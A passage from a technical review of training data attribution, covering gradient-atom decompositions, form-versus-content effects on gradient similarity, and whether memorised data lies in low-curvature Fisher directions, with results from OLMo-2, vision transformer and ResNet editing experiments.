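sin φ ≤ 2 × (size of the change) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue)

The size of the change is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(2, 1) turns the eigenvectors by about 0.6°, and the bound on the sine of that angle is 0.02. The same change to diag(1.01, 1) turns them by about 32°, but the bound is then 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

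Many eigenvalues in the long tail of a network's spectrum lie close together, so a different sample of training examples could produce very different eigenvectors there. Even the leading eigenvectors can rotate among themselves, as Liao and Kyrillidis suggested for their image classifiers.

### Sparse decompositions

A sparse decomposition approximates each gradient as a combination of only a few directions from a shared set, and these directions need not be orthogonal. In the 45° example, it could recover the two behaviours, because each gradient needs only one direction instead of two eigenvectors. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) finds such directions by keeping only a fixed fraction of the coefficients, for example the largest 10%.

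Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied the idea to a language model, Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each training pair with respect to the 2.2 million trainable parameters.
2. Project it onto the top 50 EK-FAC eigenvectors of each of the 136 LoRA matrices, which leaves 6,800 numbers.
3. Divide each number by the square root of its damped eigenvalue, so that directions of high curvature don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1.
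4. Find 500 directions, or atoms, that reconstruct these vectors, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that makes most of them zero.

Rosser measured an atom's coherence as the average cosine between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated training pairs. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 exceeded 0.1. The top five corresponded to short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. They grouped the data by the kind of task, not by topics such as science or history.

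Rosser then tested whether the atoms affect the model's behaviour by converting five of them back into changes to its weights and applying each change at five strengths in both directions. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
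| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is far too large to be chance. The other increases are less convincing, because each is the best of ten settings and a rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points. Suppression is also weaker evidence than amplification, because a large enough change to the weights can suppress a behavior by damaging the model generally. Rosser reports that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom. Testing random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the suppression is specific to the atoms.

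The atoms also depend on the method's settings. When the penalty was ten times smaller, a typical atom involved about 2,500 training pairs instead of 100 and blended unrelated patterns, and every coefficient was zero when the penalty was ten times larger. Grammar correction appeared as three atoms and code generation as five. Rosser suggests that these reflect different levels of complexity or families of programming languages. But *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning, the technique used here, inevitably splits hierarchies, so some of these splits may come from the method rather than the model.

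### Form or content?

Many of the atoms describe the form of an answer, such as one word, yes or no, or a list. We can't tell from ordinary training data whether the gradients reflect the task or the form, because the two usually go together. For example, arithmetic questions tend to have numbers as answers.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in each of seven answer formats, which gave 35 data sets. The benchmarks included trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of code. Two formats were binary (true/false and yes/no), four asked for one of four options under different labels, and one asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format. They computed 64 gradients for each data set, using only the loss on the answer.

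They compared two data sets by the average cosine between their gradients, corrected for how much the gradients vary within each set. If the average cosine is 0.08 between the sets, and 0.25 and 0.16 within them, the corrected value is

0.08 / √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4

Different benchmarks in the same class of format had corrected cosines of about 0.4. Versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format had corrected cosines near zero, about the same as unrelated data sets. The pattern held at every training stage examined, for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

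The experiment's design favours finding an effect of form over one of content, for two reasons. First, most of the answers are a single letter, digit or word, which leaves little room for the content of the task to affect the loss. Second, the corrected cosine compares the average directions of two data sets. It would barely change if the same question had similar gradients in two formats, because 63 of the 64 comparisons for each gradient involve a different question. The result applies to what the examples in a data set have in common, and Kim and colleagues did not test long answers.

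They did look for the same effect in LESS, a method that people use to select fine-tuning data for a target benchmark. LESS selects examples by the cosine between gradients, without inverting a curvature matrix. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a set of reasoning problems, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common. But letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so they were still only about 3% of the selection for MMLU.

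Rewording the target examples has a similar effect, changing much of the selection but not all of it. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the target examples that differed only in wording or layout, and ran LESS on each. For LLaMA-2-7B, two selections shared on average 48% of their combined examples, so about 65% of each selection also appeared in the other. Random selections of the same size would share about 5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the overlap was only 23% of the combined examples.

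Gu and colleagues also found that using a single layer, chosen for its strong and stable gradients, raised the average overlap from 48% to 56%. The chosen layer was always in the middle of the network.

These experiments used gradient similarity without a full curvature matrix. Dividing by M should give less weight to a format that many training examples share, so curvature-based scores may depend less on form, but neither study tested this. We can't assume that results for one kind of score hold for the other. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found negligible rank correlation between gradient similarity and scores based on the inverse Hessian, although a simple classifier fitted to each query could often predict one method's ordering of a pair from the other's.

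Schoenegger and Roth also inspected the nearest neighbours of individual examples by hand. Keyword search often matched repeated phrases in the instructions. Gradient neighbours often shared few keywords but had the same structure or way of responding. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. "Form" here includes more than layout and is close to what Rosser describes as a type of task.

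Running the sparse decomposition on the 35 data sets would test that description. If the arithmetic atom represents arithmetic, it should also appear for arithmetic questions whose answer is a letter or "true". If it represents short numerical answers, those questions should instead share atoms with trivia questions in the same format.

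## Is memorised data held in low-eigenvalue directions?

Memorised data is partly held in low-eigenvalue directions. Deleting low-curvature components from a few weight matrices removes much of what language models and image classifiers have memorised and leaves most of their other abilities intact. But deleting components chosen without measuring curvature suppresses memorised text almost as well. In one experiment, mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion to high- and low-eigenvalue directions, which the usual explanation does not predict.

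### The argument and its premises

The loss on a memorised example should be sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights should raise it steeply. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found evidence for this in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, their curvature scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with memorisation scores that other researchers had obtained by training thousands of models. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher curvature score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97% of the time.

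These scores measure curvature with respect to the pixels, not the weights. If a fully connected first layer multiplies the input x by W, changing x to x + δ has the same effect on that example as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. Sharp curvature in the pixels therefore implies curvature along some direction in the first layer's weights, but it implies nothing about later layers. Garg and colleagues also averaged the curvature over all of training, including epochs before the network had fitted the example. Once training is finished, the loss may be much less curved at that example, because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

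The link also weakens for individual images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the average input curvature over the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies. But once copying was heavy, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

The next premise is that memorised examples use nearly orthogonal directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends this view, describing memorisation as fitting features uncorrelated with the main signal, but allows that verbatim memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in the Pythia models by simulating training steps at saved checkpoints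 and measuring whether updates from other data moved the weights in a direction that helped or hurt a memorised sequence.

Sequences that the model had memorised after at most five occurrences had an average alignment close to zero for most of training. More heavily duplicated sequences had a negative average alignment, so other data kept overwriting them, which may be why the model needed so many occurrences to memorise them. Orthogonality therefore describes rare memorised text better than duplicated text. But it doesn't distinguish memorised text from other text, because sequences that the model had not memorised also had an alignment near zero.

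Averaging over the training examples flattens a direction that only one example uses. Suppose 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and one memorised example has a curvature of 50 along a direction that no other example uses. In the average, the shared direction has a curvature of about 1 and the private one has about 50/1,000 = 0.05. The private direction is therefore about 20 times flatter in the average, although the memorised example's own curvature is 50 times larger. If the training data contain k copies of the example, the private curvature is about k times larger, so duplicated examples are less likely to be held in low-curvature directions.

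Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) write in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that directions specific to individual examples "largely cancel" in the average. They can't cancel in the Fisher information F, because no example contributes negative curvature, so averaging only dilutes their curvature.

The last step goes from flat directions to weights that one can delete. Removing the component of the parameters θ along an eigenvector u moves them by −(u·θ)u. If the gradient is zero and the loss is quadratic, the average loss rises by

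½ λ (u·θ)²

Suppose u·θ = 2 for both directions in the example. Deleting the shared component raises every example's loss by 2, while deleting the private component raises the memorised example's loss by 100 but the average loss by only 0.1. Real deletions can move the weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they use a local measurement to justify a large change.

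### Why the choice of Fisher information matters

Merullo et al. and Bernstein et al. both decompose F, not the empirical Fisher M. F does not use the training labels, so its spectrum shows which weight changes affect the predictions, not which way the labels pushed the weights. A large eigenvalue of M, by contrast, can come from a wrong label that the network has not yet fitted.

The model's confidence can also produce a low eigenvalue without any private directions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, measured the gap between the two highest token scores in Pythia-2.8B. It averaged 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. If only those two tokens had appreciable probability, these gaps would give the top token probabilities of 0.99985 and 0.88, respectively.

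With those probabilities, a memorised token has nearly 700 times less weight than an ordinary one in F. In M, if the top token is the correct one, it has about 600,000 times less. Memorised text could therefore contribute little to either matrix even if its gradients lay in the same directions as those of other text. The averaging argument doesn't account for this, and we can't determine from a low eigenvalue which of the two causes is responsible.

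### Removing flat components from a language model

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They computed K-FAC matrices for its multilayer perceptron layers from about 20 million tokens, with labels sampled from the model. They then wrote each weight matrix W as a combination of the K-FAC eigenvectors w_i vⱼᵀ:

W = Σ_ij c_ij w_i vⱼᵀ, with c_ij = w_iᵀ W vⱼ

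They ranked the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They edited two of the three weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

Before editing, memorised text used the flat directions more than other text did at the input to layer 22. It activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23% more strongly, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Both kinds of text still used both ends of the spectrum.

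The main test gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and measured how often it produced the next 48 exactly. Another test used famous quotations with the last eight tokens missing. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
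|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Flat K-FAC components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet, an existing method, uses a list of passages to be forgotten to learn which weights to switch off. It did poorly on quotations, which were not on the list, and this suggests that the K-FAC edit removes something more general than BalancedSubnet does.

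The singular-value edit is the more revealing comparison. It splits a weight matrix into components ordered by size, without using gradients or training text, and removes the smallest. On the 7B model it did about as well as the K-FAC edit. The two edits differed by two of roughly 500 training passages and seven or eight of 512 quotations, and the singular-value edit gave slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit, at similar perplexity.

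Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular components may coincide with high-curvature directions, but they did not test this. Until someone does, the 7B result on text is weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorised content. Both edits also used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the amount to remove, but not to define the components.

Exact recitation is also sensitive to small errors. If each token independently had a 93% chance of being correct, only about 3% of 48-token passages would be recited exactly. A fall from 99.9% to 3.4% therefore need not mean that nearly all the stored information was lost. Independent errors at this rate can't fully explain the results, though, because they would leave 56% of the eight-token quotations intact, and the edited model recited only 16.1%. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts,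 the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so part of the text was still recoverable. They do not claim to have erased the memories, which might return after further training.

### Arithmetic, facts and rare patterns

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia, with the source article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
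| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The edit left logical reasoning mostly intact. Average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.5% across the 27 tasks of BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, some involving arithmetic. In one mathematics problem, the edited model reproduced the original's working word for word until the last sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for such errors. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that are rarely used for other text.

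Factual recall showed a similar pattern. After the edit, accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original on companies' chief executives, which are among the rarest. Low curvature therefore seems to be associated with rare use, whether or not the model has memorised a particular passage. Goodfire's own plain-language account, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, likewise groups memorised content with other rarely used patterns and calls the edit heavy-handed.

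Shrinking a model without using curvature causes similar losses in factual recall. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) either pruned weights or trained smaller models. Reducing the size by more than 30% significantly harmed the recall of facts from training, while reductions of 60% to 70% largely preserved the ability to use information in the prompt. So the gap between answering trivia questions from memory and answering them with an article supplied may arise because many kinds of damage impair factual recall, rather than because of where the facts lie in the spectrum.

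The evidence for the K-FAC basis is better in image models. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the images, and then edited its first and last multilayer perceptron layers.

| Edit to the vision transformer | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
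| Flat K-FAC components removed | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Small singular components removed | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

Here the K-FAC edit removed the memorised random labels, restored the correct answer for most of the mislabelled images, and closed almost half of the validation accuracy gap with a model trained on clean labels, which reached 77.2%. The singular-value edit removed the random labels equally well but recovered less.

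### Exact matrices, layer by layer

K-FAC's eigenvectors are approximate, so Bernstein and colleagues repeated the test in a network small enough to calculate them exactly. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional classifier, to 100% training accuracy on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one that included 500 images of random noise with random labels and one in which 10% of the real images had wrong labels. For each layer, they projected the weights onto the top k eigenvectors of the exact F and measured accuracy again.

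With the noise images, the first layer separated the two kinds of data. At k ≈ 45, accuracy on real training and test images was close to its maximum, while the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned, though this was still above the 10% expected by chance. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as k increased, and the top 5% or so of the directions held nearly all of the layer's useful information.

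For wrong labels, the result depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to compute F. The first layer distinguished correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones in either case, though it did not remove the memorised labels completely. In the second-to-last convolutional layer, F computed from correctly labelled images separated the two groups clearly and recovered some of the true labels. F computed from a sample of the whole training set separated them much less clearly. When they combined all the layers, ignoring the relations between them, only F computed from correctly labelled images separated the two groups.

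This dependence limits the method's use for finding memorised data, because building the clean matrix requires knowing which labels are wrong. It also suggests a gap in the averaging argument. If each mislabelled image had its own direction, averaging over the whole training set would divide that image's curvature by tens of thousands, and including those images would hardly matter. The mislabelled images may instead share directions, in which case averaging would divide their common curvature by only about ten, because they make up a tenth of the data.

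### Memorised tasks

Bernstein and colleagues also tested a small transformer on sequences of pairs (x, y), where x has five entries and y = w·x. The model must infer the hidden vector w from the earlier pairs to predict the last y. Training used a limited set of values for w. The model's predictions for new values of w first improved, then got worse as it memorised the training values.

Projecting the second block's multilayer perceptron onto its top Fisher eigenvectors partly reversed this. Predictions for new vectors improved, closing roughly half the gap to the best earlier checkpoint, while predictions for the memorised vectors got worse. Applying the same projection to any other part of the model made both worse. The memorised item here is a vector w that many sequences share, so the average would dilute a direction specific to one w by the number of training vectors, not the number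 of sequences.

### Mislabelled images across the spectrum

Bernstein and colleagues report participation ratios, which measure how widely the contributions to an eigenvalue are spread, only for the first layer. In the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the largest eigenvalues to the smallest. Real images dominated the largest eigenvalues, and noise images contributed mainly to the smallest, as expected from the averaging argument.

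In the network trained with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio across the whole spectrum. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that low-eigenvalue directions are specific to memorised examples. In the same layer, projecting onto the top directions still harmed the memorised labels more than the correct ones, so this selective damage doesn't show that mislabelled images contribute disproportionately to the low-eigenvalue directions. A likely explanation is that a disturbance can change memorised labels while leaving ordinary predictions intact.

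The choice of matrix may explain part of this result, because F does not use the labels. Bathula and Joshi used actual labels when they found that mislabelled examples contributed most to spreading the gradients' variance. They also measured the last layer partway through training, so their finding is compatible with the constant ratio.

The first layer is also too small for the argument to hold literally. In a standard ResNet-20 it has 432 weights, which is too few to give each of 500 noise images its own orthogonal direction, and far too few for 50,000 photographs. A direction that only one image uses has a participation ratio of 1/n, so if each image had its own direction, the ratio would fall by much more than tenfold.

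Bernstein and colleagues also tested more directly whether noise images share directions. They took the Fisher information of a single image, which has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues for ten classes, and removed its leading eigenvectors from the weights. Removing nine directions of one noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on real training images stayed at 100%. The noise images evidently share directions. They may lie low in the spectrum because they are a small group, only 1% of the data, rather than because they are 500 isolated cases.

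After the directions of one mislabelled image were removed, the model still predicted the wrong labels for 99.8% of the mislabelled images. The targeted image returned to its true label more often than it kept the wrong one. Mislabelled images thus look more like the isolated examples in the averaging argument than the noise images do, but they are the ones that the first layer's spectrum fails to separate.

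### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to explain why deleting memorised content helps. Each example has r informative features, whose signs determine the r entries of its correct label, and d "barcode" features drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Informative feature j is either μ_j or −μ_j, and the matching label entry is a_j or −a_j. In the training data, the sign of label entry j is flipped with probability ρ_j.

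The barcode carries no information about the labels, so with infinite data least squares would give it coefficients of zero. In a finite sample, the barcode correlates with the flips by chance, and the fitted model uses this correlation to reproduce some of them.

The informative features can't explain all the variation that the flips introduce. The unexplained variance, summed over the label entries, is

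σ² = Σ_j a_j² (1 − (1 − 2ρ_j)²)

Fitting the informative features leaves n − r degrees of freedom. Regressing pure noise on d barcode features then gives a set of coefficients whose expected squared length is

σ² d / (n − r − d − 1)

provided that n − r > d + 1. On a new example, the barcode is independent of everything else and has variance 1 in each entry, so these coefficients add exactly this amount to the expected squared error. Deleting them after training removes it.

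With one informative feature (a = 1), a flip probability of 0.1 (so σ² = 0.36) and 100 barcode features, deleting the barcode reduces the error by 0.36 when there are 202 examples. The reduction falls to 0.036 with 1,102 examples, because chance correlations are weaker in a larger sample.

Anyone editing a real network has to identify the barcode directions from the spectrum. For this linear model, F is the average outer product of the features, and its eigenvalues are about 1 in barcode directions and about μ_j² in informative ones. As with outliers in random matrices, the two kinds of direction separate cleanly only if μ_j² exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.7 for 202 examples and 1.3 for 1,102. Below this threshold, the eigenvectors mix informative and barcode features, so removing low-eigenvalue directions also removes useful information. Bernstein and colleagues find that keeping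 every direction gives the lowest error when few labels are wrong, but that removing some directions is better when more labels are wrong.

The model shows why deletion can improve predictions, but it assumes the link between memorisation and low eigenvalues. An informative feature with μ² = 0.25 would have the lowest eigenvalue, so deleting directions in order of increasing eigenvalue would remove it first. The barcode also has no directions private to one example, because every example has a random value on every barcode feature. Under the condition n − r > d + 1, the model has too few parameters to fit every label, so it describes partial overfitting rather than the complete memorisation in the experiments.

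### Does deletion reveal where training data had influence?

Deletion and influence answer different questions. To first order, deleting the component along u changes a query's loss by

−(u·θ)(u·g_q)

The matching term in an influence estimate replaces −u·θ with example i's projection, u·g_i, divided by λ + δ, so only the influence depends on a particular training example. For instance, a component of the weights may be left over from random initialisation. Deleting it can still change the predictions if the rest of the network has adapted to it, even though it did not come from any training example.

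Very different deletions can also suppress the same text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, without using curvature, removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They searched for heads that GPT-2-XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and switched off 729 of its 1,200. The number of training sequences it could recite from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set of 558, and removing those reduced the number of recited sequences to 1,133.

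Removing 729 heads at random suppressed even more recitation, leaving 330 sequences still recited, but raised perplexity to 146.82. A badly damaged model can't recite, so suppression is evidence about memory only when the model's other abilities survive. Even then, it doesn't identify a unique location for the memorised data. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by changing late multilayer perceptron layers and leaving attention alone, while Eichin and colleagues found that changing a single attention head was enough to suppress it in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

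Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much a simulated update on a memorised sequence lowered that sequence's loss through each parameter. The highest-ranked were mostly in the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Setting these to zero harmed the model on ordinary text as quickly as on memorised text. Outside the embeddings, zeroing fewer than one in a thousand parameters stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reproducing almost all of the 64 memorised sequences, with little effect on other text. The measured influence therefore predicted the effect of deletion in the rest of the network but not in the embeddings, where much of the influence lay.

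Research on editing facts is a reason for similar caution, because it shows that an edit can work well in a layer that does not appear to store the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly. They estimated which layers stored each fact by corrupting the input and then restoring parts of the network's activity. They then edited the weights to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the estimated location raised this to only 94.8%. Replacing a fact is, however, a different operation from deleting a component.

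Retraining offers more direct evidence about influence. The ASTRA experiments showed that flatter directions help to predict the results of retraining, but they did not separate memorised images from the others. One could continue training from the same checkpoint twice, with and without a set of passages that the model comes to memorise, and decompose the difference between the two sets of weights in the Fisher eigenbasis. The same comparison could be made for passages that the model never memorises. If the averaging argument is right, a larger share of the difference should lie in low-eigenvalue directions for the memorised passages.
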